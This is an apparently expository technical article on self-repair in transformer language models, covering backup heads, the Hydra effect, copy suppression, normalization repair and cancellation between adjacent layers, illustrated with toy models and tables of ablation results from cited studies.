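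Another approach is to find one circuit and then search for a second, penalizing it for reusing edges from the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this on the name task in GPT-2 and found subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common. Each chose the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. But removing either subgraph from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the subgraphs were the two inputs to an OR, removing one should have left the other to supply the answer. A subgraph can be sufficient when everything else is set to zero without being sufficient when only the other subgraph is missing. The search also favored subgraphs whose removal damages the model, so it was unlikely to return a pair that could replace each other.

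*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the model's behavior on a task about whether things are animate, removed it, and searched the remaining edges for another. In all four models tested, the best circuits found in this second search recovered almost none of that behavior. This is evidence against a second compact circuit for the task, but a substitute could still exist if it is spread over many more edges or if finding it requires different data or a different search objective.

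## Backup: later components that respond when another is removed

A backup component contributes little to the answer while another component supplies it, and contributes more once a researcher removes that component. This differs from simultaneous redundancy, in which both components write the answer on the clean run.

Philosophers call this pattern preemption. Either of two causes could have produced the outcome, but one kept the other from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates it with a loan application. Alice has bad credit, but the lender rejects her because she is a woman and never checks her credit. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and rejected her because of it. Changing her gender would not have changed the decision, even though her gender was the reason for it.

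The computer scientist Joseph Halpern deals with such cases by holding part of the actual situation fixed while changing the suspected cause. Suppose we hold fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check and change only her gender. She then gets the loan, so her gender counts as a cause. Measuring a direct effect in a network is much the same, because it holds the later components at their clean values.

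### A backup that repairs everything

The one-line model from earlier can show complete backup. The first component adds $a$ to the answer, and a later component adds whatever is missing from a total of 2:

$$\text{output} = a + f(a), \qquad f(a) = \max(0,\; 2 - a)$$

On the clean run $a = 2$, so the later component adds nothing.

| Intervention | First component | Later component | Output | Effect |
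|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| Zero the first, let the later one respond | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero the first, freeze the later one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Zero the later one | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first component's contribution and direct effect are both 2, but its total effect is 0. Real backup is usually partial. If the later component made up 70% of the shortfall, zeroing the first would lower the output from 2 to 1.4, a total effect of 0.6.

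Ablation results alone cannot distinguish this case from simultaneous redundancy. In the earlier example with a ceiling, removing either component also has no effect, and removing both lowers the output to zero. But on the clean run, both components wrote the full answer in that example, while only the first did here.

Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and writes that ordinary ablation would find the first component but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup partly, not fully, makes up for the first component's removal. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives an example of complete backup, in a diagram of neurons that either fire or don't. One neuron causes another to fire, but when the first is switched off, a third makes the second fire anyway. Removing the first neuron therefore doesn't change whether the second fires, so ablation misses the actual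 cause as well.

Finding the backup is even harder. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the component being backed up and then test the others again.

### Knocking out the name movers

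Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads by accident. Their circuit for the name task had several copies of each type of head, and they wanted to check that they hadn't missed any. They replaced the outputs of all three name movers at once with averages over the three-name prompts. These heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer, so removing them should have greatly reduced the logit difference, but it fell by only 5%.

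They then repeated their path patching experiment with the name movers still missing, to see which heads now affected the answer directly. Several heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main ones supporting the right name. The two negative name movers also did less harm, and one of them, 10.7, now helped. The other heads therefore made up for the loss by writing more in favor of "Mary" and less against it.

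Some of the heads that now supported the right name were S-inhibition heads, which were already part of the circuit. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect of more than 2%, and called them backup name movers. They describe the selection as arbitrary and report that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

Only four of the eight backup name mover heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and writes in favor of it, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

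Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behavior was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's activations at each step. The network has to keep working with parts missing, so it might learn substitutes for them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. At the last token of each prompt, they measured both the contribution of each attention and MLP layer to the logit of the model's most likely next token and the total effect on that logit of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

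For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's contribution. This was unexpected, because removing a layer takes away what it wrote and may also damage later layers that rely on it, which should make the total effect at least as large as the contribution. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond.

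To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and recalculated the contribution of every other layer. In their worked examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after an earlier attention layer was ablated, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They admit that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the compensation is usually incomplete.

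The MLP layers compensated differently. On the clean run, many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the token the model favored. When an attention layer that promoted this token was removed, they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this behavior erasure, and use a toy model to show how it differs from backup. If one component adds $a$ and a later one responds by adding $-a$, the output is zero whether or not the first component is present. The first component's total effect is zero, as with complete backup, but in erasure the later component cancels its contribution even when nothing has been removed.

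In both cases, the later component's contribution rises when a researcher ablates the earlier one. A backup whose contribution goes from 0 to 1 and an erasing layer whose contribution goes from −1 to 0 provide the same amount of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues' overall measure of compensation adds the two.

By that measure, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. Ablating an early layer often had a large total effect even though it contributed almost nothing directly. The lost contribution and the compensation were most closely related at attention layer 23 of 32, where one explained 92% of the variance in the other. But almost all of the compensation when that layer was ablated came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure is therefore only weak evidence that later layers contain backups, though it is good evidence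 that they respond predictably.

DeepMind trained the model without dropout or any method that skips whole layers at random. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout might still strengthen it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers, which is a large disturbance. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one attention head at a time while models processed ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training dataset. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text, then measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They usually looked at the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most, because most heads matter on only a small share of tokens.

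Self-repair appeared in many later heads across the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. It was rarely complete on average, and it varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. The rest of the model offset very little of the lost contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

For some heads, the contribution barely predicted the effect of removal. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M often contributed a lot, but its contribution on a token had no clear relationship with how much the logit changed when Rushing and Nanda removed the head. They had suspected that the weak correlations in the Hydra study came from ablating whole layers. That explanation is unlikely, because they also found weak correlations when they removed single heads.

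Some self-repair occurred without any later head or MLP. Heads in the last layer of a Pythia model showed it even though only the final normalization comes after them. Removing a head usually reduces the number that the normalization divides by, and this causes the repair. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, the divisor decreased for 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with one from other text, 99% when it was replaced with the head's average output, and 100% when it was replaced with zeros.

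Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. The estimate depends heavily on how they handled extreme values. On some tokens the repair was many times larger than the contribution, so they counted any share above 100% as 100% and any negative share as zero. They note that the average could partly reflect normalization offsetting the whole contribution in about 30% of cases. Choosing tokens with large contributions probably also raises the estimate, because other components are then likely to promote the same token.

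Much of the remaining repair in the final MLP layer came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, that layer has 11,008 neurons, but the one that compensated most for removing head 30.8 offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. These neurons were mostly erasing on the clean run and erased less when the head was removed. The neurons that compensated most also varied from prompt to prompt. When head 10.11 was removed from Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

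The response isn't limited to a few neurons, however. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out. The changes in the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the entire layer's repair.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates backup from reduced opposition more cleanly. It studies retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, and measures their effect on the logit difference in GPT-2 XL. Ablating the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair:

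| Source of repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less | 0.32 |
| Net increase from all other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Normalization | 0.14 |

The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include the effects of other components that had been working against the answer. With twenty or more heads ablated, this part was at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression.

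### Do the backup heads take over?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the original backup heads more closely, measuring each head's pure effect (by denoising) and its noising effect on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the name task in GPT-2 small. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names.

| Name mover | Pure effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
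| 9.6 | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |

All three heads have a smaller effect under noising, and the effect of head 9.6 changes sign. Corrupting it on the clean prompt raises the logit difference by 0.473. Head 9.6 ranks second out of 144 heads by pure effect, but a researcher who used only noising would rank it 142nd and conclude that it hurts performance.

As with head 9.9 earlier, the negative interactions do not show whether other heads were already supplying the answer. To test for backup directly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising effect of each backup head twice, once with the three name movers intact and once with all three ablated. A head that compensates for the missing name movers should have a larger effect when they are ablated.

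| Backup head | Behavior described by Wang and colleagues | Interaction | Noising effect, name movers intact | Noising effect, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
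| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | Writes against "John" | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 11.2 | Writes in favor of "John" | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers gain almost no effect. The clearest case of backup is head 10.2, whose effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, although it copies both names. Head 11.2 changes even more, but it starts out hurting the task, and much of its change comes from no longer doing so. Resemblance to a name mover is therefore a poor predictor of whether a head will replace one.

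A head's own interaction also does not predict how much it gains. Head 10.10 has the most negative interaction of the eight and gains nothing, while 10.2 has a small interaction and gains 0.26. A head's interaction measures how it depends on the whole rest of the model, of which the name movers are only one part.

The largest change came from negative name mover 10.7, a head outside the backup group. When the name movers were missing, its noising effect rose by about 1.5, from −1.25 to +0.27. The increases for the eight backup heads add up to about 1.1. These are separate measurements and do not sum to the total repair, but they suggest that an explanation based only on the eight backup heads leaves out a large part of what happens.

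Knocking out the entire circuit gives another reason for caution. Ablating all the heads outside the 26-head circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Without the circuit, the other heads as a group therefore push the model toward the wrong name instead of acting as a backup.

Gong and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about the backup heads. In their experiments on the same task, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the combined contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The increase was larger when more name movers were removed, while the contributions of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

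To check that this increase supported the answer, they removed the name movers while freezing the eight backup heads at their clean outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when they removed the name movers alone. This is about half of the 1.11 increase in the heads' contribution, perhaps because later components compensated in turn.

The two studies are compatible because a group can respond strongly even if several of its members do not. Gong and colleagues report the contribution of the whole group. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, two heads, 10.2 and 11.2, account for about four-fifths of the group's total increase.

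Gong and colleagues also search for backups by ablating each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them absent, and ranking the heads by how much the size of the effect grows. This avoids testing every combination of heads, since it takes only two runs per head plus two shared reference runs. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

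The eight heads this search ranked highest were not exactly the eight Wang and colleagues had chosen. Freezing the search's eight after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the original group. The original list, which used an arbitrary threshold, therefore seems to have missed some of the heads that do the most repair.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with how much repair each head provided in twelve further tests, covering four types of head. The correlation was positive in eleven of the tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

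### Why later components compensate

Parameters that only protect against missing attention heads would seem to be wasted, since nobody removes heads from a model in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would give an advantage to a network that could compensate. These accidental failures would act like dropout, though nobody designed them to.

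Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation in which compensation is always useful. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, and many layers act to correct the errors in it. The toy function $\max(0, 2 - a)$ works this way, adding whatever $a$ lacks to reach the target of 2. A head that did the same would add little when another head had already supplied what was needed, and more when it had not, whatever the reason.

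If this is right, backup heads should sometimes move names themselves, and on more general text they do. Wang and colleagues had already said that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts may look redundant because researchers test them on a narrow task. The hypothesis also predicts that backup heads should start moving names when they receive a stream in which no name mover has acted. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names.

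A further prediction is that a head should write less if its own output is already in the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output to its own input and running it again. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less as they added more of its output. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, contrary to the prediction.

The iterative inference hypothesis does not fit all heads. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that later components do not seem to compensate when previous token heads or induction heads are removed. Some tasks may be too basic to need repeating, while others may take too many steps for a later layer to repeat, such as those of the S-inhibition heads, which depend on a chain of earlier heads. Iterative inference is therefore a better explanation for heads that write the answer than for heads that prepare information for other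 heads.

Some self-repair may instead be a side effect of ablation, which can put the model in unnatural states that training did not prepare it to handle. If this were the main cause, self-repair should depend strongly on which values replace the component's output, and it should shrink when the intervention keeps activations close to natural ones. It should also depend more on the size of the disturbance than on which component was removed.

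The normalization results partly support this view, because that repair follows from arithmetic. Replacing a component's output with zeros (zero ablation) can change the length of the residual stream the most, and it can also produce the most repair. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately, and this finding made them more cautious. They suggest either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation.

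The backup heads in the name task do not behave like a side effect of this kind. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept 16 that matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the search for backup heads performed slightly worse than chance, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the response. When they froze the normalization, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while other heads lost theirs.

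Self-repair also occurs under less artificial damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports it in Pythia-410M after the weights of retrieval heads were rounded to 4 bits. Such rounding is a common way to compress models, although the settings used here were deliberately poor. The heads still ran on the actual prompt, but less accurately.

Small changes also help distinguish the two explanations, because a corrector should respond in proportion to what is missing, while a side effect of unnatural activations might appear only after a large disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues, who argue that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the clean run, found a nearly proportional response in most of the later units they tested. They found this even when they kept the altered activation between its values on two real prompts. This favors a mechanism the model uses in normal operation,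 though the altered activation and the rest of the stream could still form a combination that no prompt produces.

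## Cancellation: components that write against each other

Two components cancel when their contributions to the same value have opposite signs, so one removes part of what the other adds. This is erasure if the later component writes against the earlier one because of what the earlier one wrote, and independent opposition if it would have written the same thing regardless of what the earlier one wrote.

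The one-line model from earlier shows the difference. The first component adds $a = 2$ to the answer. In one version, a later component subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds. In the other, it always subtracts 1.4.

| | Erasure, $f(a) = -0.7a$ | Independent opposition, $f = -1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first component | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution of the later component | −1.4 | −1.4 |
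| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Output with the first component set to zero | 0 | −1.4 |
| Total effect of the first component | 0.6 | 2 |
| Total effect of the later component | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The clean run is identical in both versions, so a researcher cannot distinguish them from contributions alone. The first component's direct effect is 2 in both, and ablating the later component also has the same effect in both. To distinguish them, a researcher has to change the first component and check whether the later one's output changes.

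### Heads that clear an earlier head's output

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a transformer has far more neurons and attention head outputs than residual stream dimensions. They speculated that some components free up space by cancelling vectors that earlier components wrote.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ was still present in the stream $x$ at each later point, using

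$$\text{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

For head 0.2, this ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed about 91% of its output.

The six heads could still have been writing against head 0.2 regardless of its output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from what the six heads copy, without changing where they attend. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the opposition was a response to head 0.2.

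They then measured how this affects direct logit attribution, using the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples of training text. When head 0.2 seemed to favor one of the two tokens, the erasing heads tended to favor the other (correlation −0.70). On average, the erasing heads canceled about 61% of head 0.2's contribution, close to the 70% in the example above.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which head 0.2 appears to help with the answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head contributed to "bottom" over "top", but its contribution was about the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text. Four other heads with large contributions behaved normally, in that their contributions changed a great deal under the same test.

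Head 0.2's contribution is misleading for two reasons. Later heads remove most of it, and what it favors has little to do with the prompt. The second problem would exist even without erasure, because direct logit attribution counts a constant output in full. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. They also chose the answers to match the direction in which the head writes, so the prompts show only that such cases exist.

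### Copy suppression

The negative name movers in the name task attend to "Mary" and write against it, which looks like a defect. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one of these heads, 10.7, by studying it on ordinary web text instead of the name task.

McDougall and colleagues give the example of the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and writes against it, which leaves more probability for "war". The head does this for almost any token that the model is about to repeat. They checked this in the weights, using simplified inputs that each represent a single token. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head attends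 to that token more than to any other.

To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those only the part that lowers the prediction of that same token. This stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

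Copy suppression is erasure, but the head responds to a prediction, whichever components made it. On the name task, the name movers make that prediction. Ablating them leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress, so the name movers' total effect is smaller than their contribution. McDougall and colleagues summed the changes in later heads' contributions after this ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

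Backup heads supplied the rest by a different route. Both kinds of head respond to the name movers through where they attend, but in opposite ways:

| Head type | When the name movers promote a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

This account is incomplete. If the heads responded only to the predicted token, the name movers' output along that token's unembedding vector should control their response. But it controls only part of the negative heads' response and has little effect on most backup heads. McDougall and colleagues did not identify what else these heads detect.

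Head 11.10, the other negative head, also responds to 10.7. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more. This route explains up to half of 10.7's effect on the model's loss through later components.

A negative contribution on one task is a poor guide to whether a component is useful. In the name task, the right answer is always a word that has already appeared in the prompt, so a head that suppresses copying always hurts. On ordinary text, the same head lowers the model's loss. Removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, though McDougall and colleagues do not know whether this effect on confidence is why such heads form.

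### Measuring the response with doses

The researchers who studied copy suppression knew what the head responds to. Ahmad and colleagues looked for a general rule. They used the dose scale described earlier, which runs from +1 (a component's clean value) to −1 (its value on the matched prompt).

In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The output is the average logit of words such as "True" minus that of words such as "False", with the sign set so that a correct verdict is positive. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

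The experiment places one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose on the prompt.
2. Set the core to the mirror-image dose on the partner prompt, and record the activation of a later unit there.
3. Put that activation into the later unit on the first prompt, with the core still at its chosen dose.
4. Take the drop in the output as the later unit's effect at that dose.
5. Repeat for other doses.

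Ahmad and colleagues propose that the results lie on a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is the effect of unit $r$ and $\lambda$ is the dose given to the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how the unit responds to the core. The baseline $\text{own}_r$ is what remains at the midpoint, where the core no longer distinguishes true from false. True and false statements share a slope but have separate baselines.

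The law distinguishes the two kinds of cancellation in the one-line model. Suppose the first component writes 2 on one prompt and −2 on its partner, so a dose of $\lambda$ sets its output to $2\lambda$. The erasing component cancels 70% of that output. The independent component writes −1.4 on the first prompt and +1.4 on the partner, whatever the dose. For comparison, the last column shows a complete backup, which brings the total to 2 on the first prompt and −2 on the partner.

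| Dose | Effect of the erasing component | Effect of the independent component | Effect of the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.8 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.8 | −2.8 | 8 |

Erasure appears entirely in the slope and independent opposition entirely in the baseline, even though they have the same effect on the clean run. The backup also has a negative slope, but its positive baseline exactly offsets this at a dose of +1. A component that wrote −1.4 on both prompts would show zero effect throughout, because the method only detects differences between the prompts.

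Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues count these as following the law. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. One counterweight in Gemma had a baseline of −0.10 and a slope of −0.73 on false statements. The line therefore gives an effect of −0.83 on the clean run and +0.62 at a dose of −1. The measured values were −0.72 and +0.61.

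They fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at those two doses, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth and roughly straight, although a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the two doses better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the lines no longer fit.

### Opposition already present, or several causes

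The nearly linear response is the main reason Ahmad and colleagues think self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model. Ordinary ablation compares only two states of a component, so it cannot distinguish a later unit that switches on only when the core's signal is low from one that always responds in proportion to it. The response of a unit that switches on would stay flat until the core's signal fell below some level, then rise. Most of the units they tested began to change as soon as the dose did. On this view, a counterweight opposes the core's signal all the time, and ablating the core only removes the signal it opposes.

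The negative slopes support part of this, because they show that the later units depend on the core in normal operation. To tell whether a unit was opposing the answer, we also need its clean effect, since the backup in the table has a negative slope but no effect on the clean run. In all four models, the example that Ahmad and colleagues feature opposed the correct verdict at first, and came to support it as they weakened and then reversed the core's signal. They also estimate that only 39% of the median unit's clean effect came from the core, so much of what these units do is independent of it.

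They repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers fit the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest were those of backup heads 11.2 (−0.13) and 10.2 (−0.08), which also gained the most effect when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

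Head 11.10 was an exception because its response was curved. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it responded to the core mainly through head 10.7. When they also controlled the dose of 10.7, the curve straightened and its slope almost quadrupled. This fits the interaction that McDougall and colleagues had found between the two heads.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation, and identified normalization and a sparse set of neurons as two separate causes. Ahmad and colleagues reply that ordinary ablation gives every prompt a different dose, which would make even a regular response look noisy. That is plausible, but they tested the law on averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so their results don't show that the variation between individual tokens disappears once the dose is controlled.

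Ahmad and colleagues' results also don't rule out normalization as a separate cause. In the units they checked, it explained at most 4.5% of the change, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated for the repair of ablated heads. But the experiments differ, because deleting a component usually shrinks the stream, while swapping in its value from another prompt may not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their figure does not apply to deletion. Their law therefore describes how later units respond, and the normalization term in the identity is a further source of repair.

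The evidence for the law is also narrow. Apart from the name task, it comes from one true-or-false question, measured at a single token. The later units all had weights that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about units in general. The size of a unit's slope correlated with how closely the core's output direction matched the directions the unit reads, which suggests that the response is built into the weights. But the match predicted the unit's clean effect about equally well.

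### How much of a model writes against its own answer

The opposition described so far comes from a few identified components. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured the total by computing how much every neuron and every attention channel (one of the numbers a head writes with) contributed to the logit of the predicted token. Across 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, each unit of net contribution combines about eight units in favor of the token with seven against it.

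The ratio depends on the size of the components. Splitting a head into channels exposes cancellation within the head, so a count by whole heads would give a lower ratio. The number of important components also depends on which total is used. In Oskin's main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 components are enough to reach 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored takes 23,971, about half the model's components.

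The opposing mass could be a sign that the model evaluates its answer and computes evidence against it. Oskin tested this with pairs of positions that have the same last four tokens but different confident predictions. At each position, the token predicted at the other is a natural candidate for suppression. He compared the opposition to that token with the opposition to another plausible token and to a random one.

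| Model | Token that lost | Another plausible token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

*Negative contributions divided by positive ones (median).*

Relative to its support, the losing token met no more opposition than a token there was no reason to suppress. Removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token also raised its logit about as much as the same operation raised the other plausible token's. Oskin concludes that the losing token loses because the components supporting the winning token write more strongly. In his main model, about three quarters of the opposing mass comes from each component's average activation rather than its response to the prompt. In Gemma and Qwen, the share is only about a quarter.

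This result is compatible with copy suppression, even though both studies include GPT-2 small. Head 10.7 targets a specific token, but its output is a small part of a sum over 46,080 components and matters most on a minority of tokens, so a median over many predictions could easily hide its effect. Targeted suppression exists, but the total amount of opposition doesn't measure it.

### Opposition between neighboring layers

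Cancellation also appears in measurements that don't involve an answer token. For each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compared the direction of the layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to. In much of the first half of the model, the two tended to point in opposite directions, which the paper interprets as layers erasing features. But opposite directions alone don't show whether a layer is erasing a feature or writing something unrelated that happens to point the other way.

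Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew during it. When they scaled a layer's output up or down in the next layer's input, the next layer's opposition rose or fell nearly in proportion, so at least part of the opposition is erasure of the earlier layer's output.

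They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. Their main evidence is that the next layer seems selective. Among the directions that made up most of the previous layer's output, it reversed some almost completely and strengthened others. They say they did not test the hypothesis directly.

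Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a simpler explanation. They removed the previous layer's output from the input to the next MLP and split what the next layer writes along that output into three parts:

$$\text{next layer's projection} = A + C - D$$

$A$ is what attention writes along the direction, and $C$ is what the MLP writes along it independently, even when the direction is absent. $D$, the damping, is the MLP's erasure, measured as how much less the MLP writes along the direction when it is present. Over the training of OLMo-1B, $C$ hardly changed while $D$ grew from 0.004 to 0.304, and the layers began to cancel once $D$ exceeded $A + C$.

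The damping comes from the activation function. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which first passes through a gate such as SiLU, $t/(1+e^{-t})$. SiLU is slightly negative when $t$ is below zero, so a closed gate still lets a little through with its sign reversed. Suppose a neuron reads 2 along some direction and writes back along the same one. With the gate at $t = 1$, it adds 2 × 0.73 = 1.46. With the gate at $t = -1$, it adds 2 × (−0.27) = −0.54, which removes about a quarter of what it read.

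In the ten gated models studied, 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token, and most neurons in the middle layers wrote roughly along the direction they read. Their summed outputs shrank the average direction by 15% to 46% at each MLP.

If the next layer selectively cancelled parts of the previous layer's output, it should damp that output at the current token more than it damps an unrelated vector. For the unrelated vector, Dam and Gopalakrishnan used the same previous layer's output at a different token. In all ten models, the next MLP damped the unrelated output slightly more. They also repeated the test that had suggested selectivity, using the same model and text, and found the same mixture of reversed and strengthened directions for the unrelated output.

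They then removed the cause of the cancellation by gradually setting the negative side of the gate to zero while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.18 to +0.02, but stayed at −0.17 in a control run with the normal gate. The change made the model somewhat worse, raising its loss by 0.165 nats. The same procedure also ended the cancellation in Llama-3.2-1B.

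The damping is indiscriminate only on average, since in each model the next MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not test whether the MLP singles out particular features. GPT-2 has no gates. Its MLPs also damp earlier outputs, but its adjacent layers reinforce each other overall, so the explanation doesn't apply to the negative heads in the name task.

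### What a large contribution can mean

In a gated model, we should expect later components to partly oppose a large contribution, whatever its content. Suppose a component contributes 2 to a logit and the next MLP damps its output by 30%. The part of the MLP's response along that output then contributes −0.6, even if the component's contribution favored the correct answer. Unless the MLP damps other outputs less, the −0.6 is not evidence that it suppresses this one because of its content.

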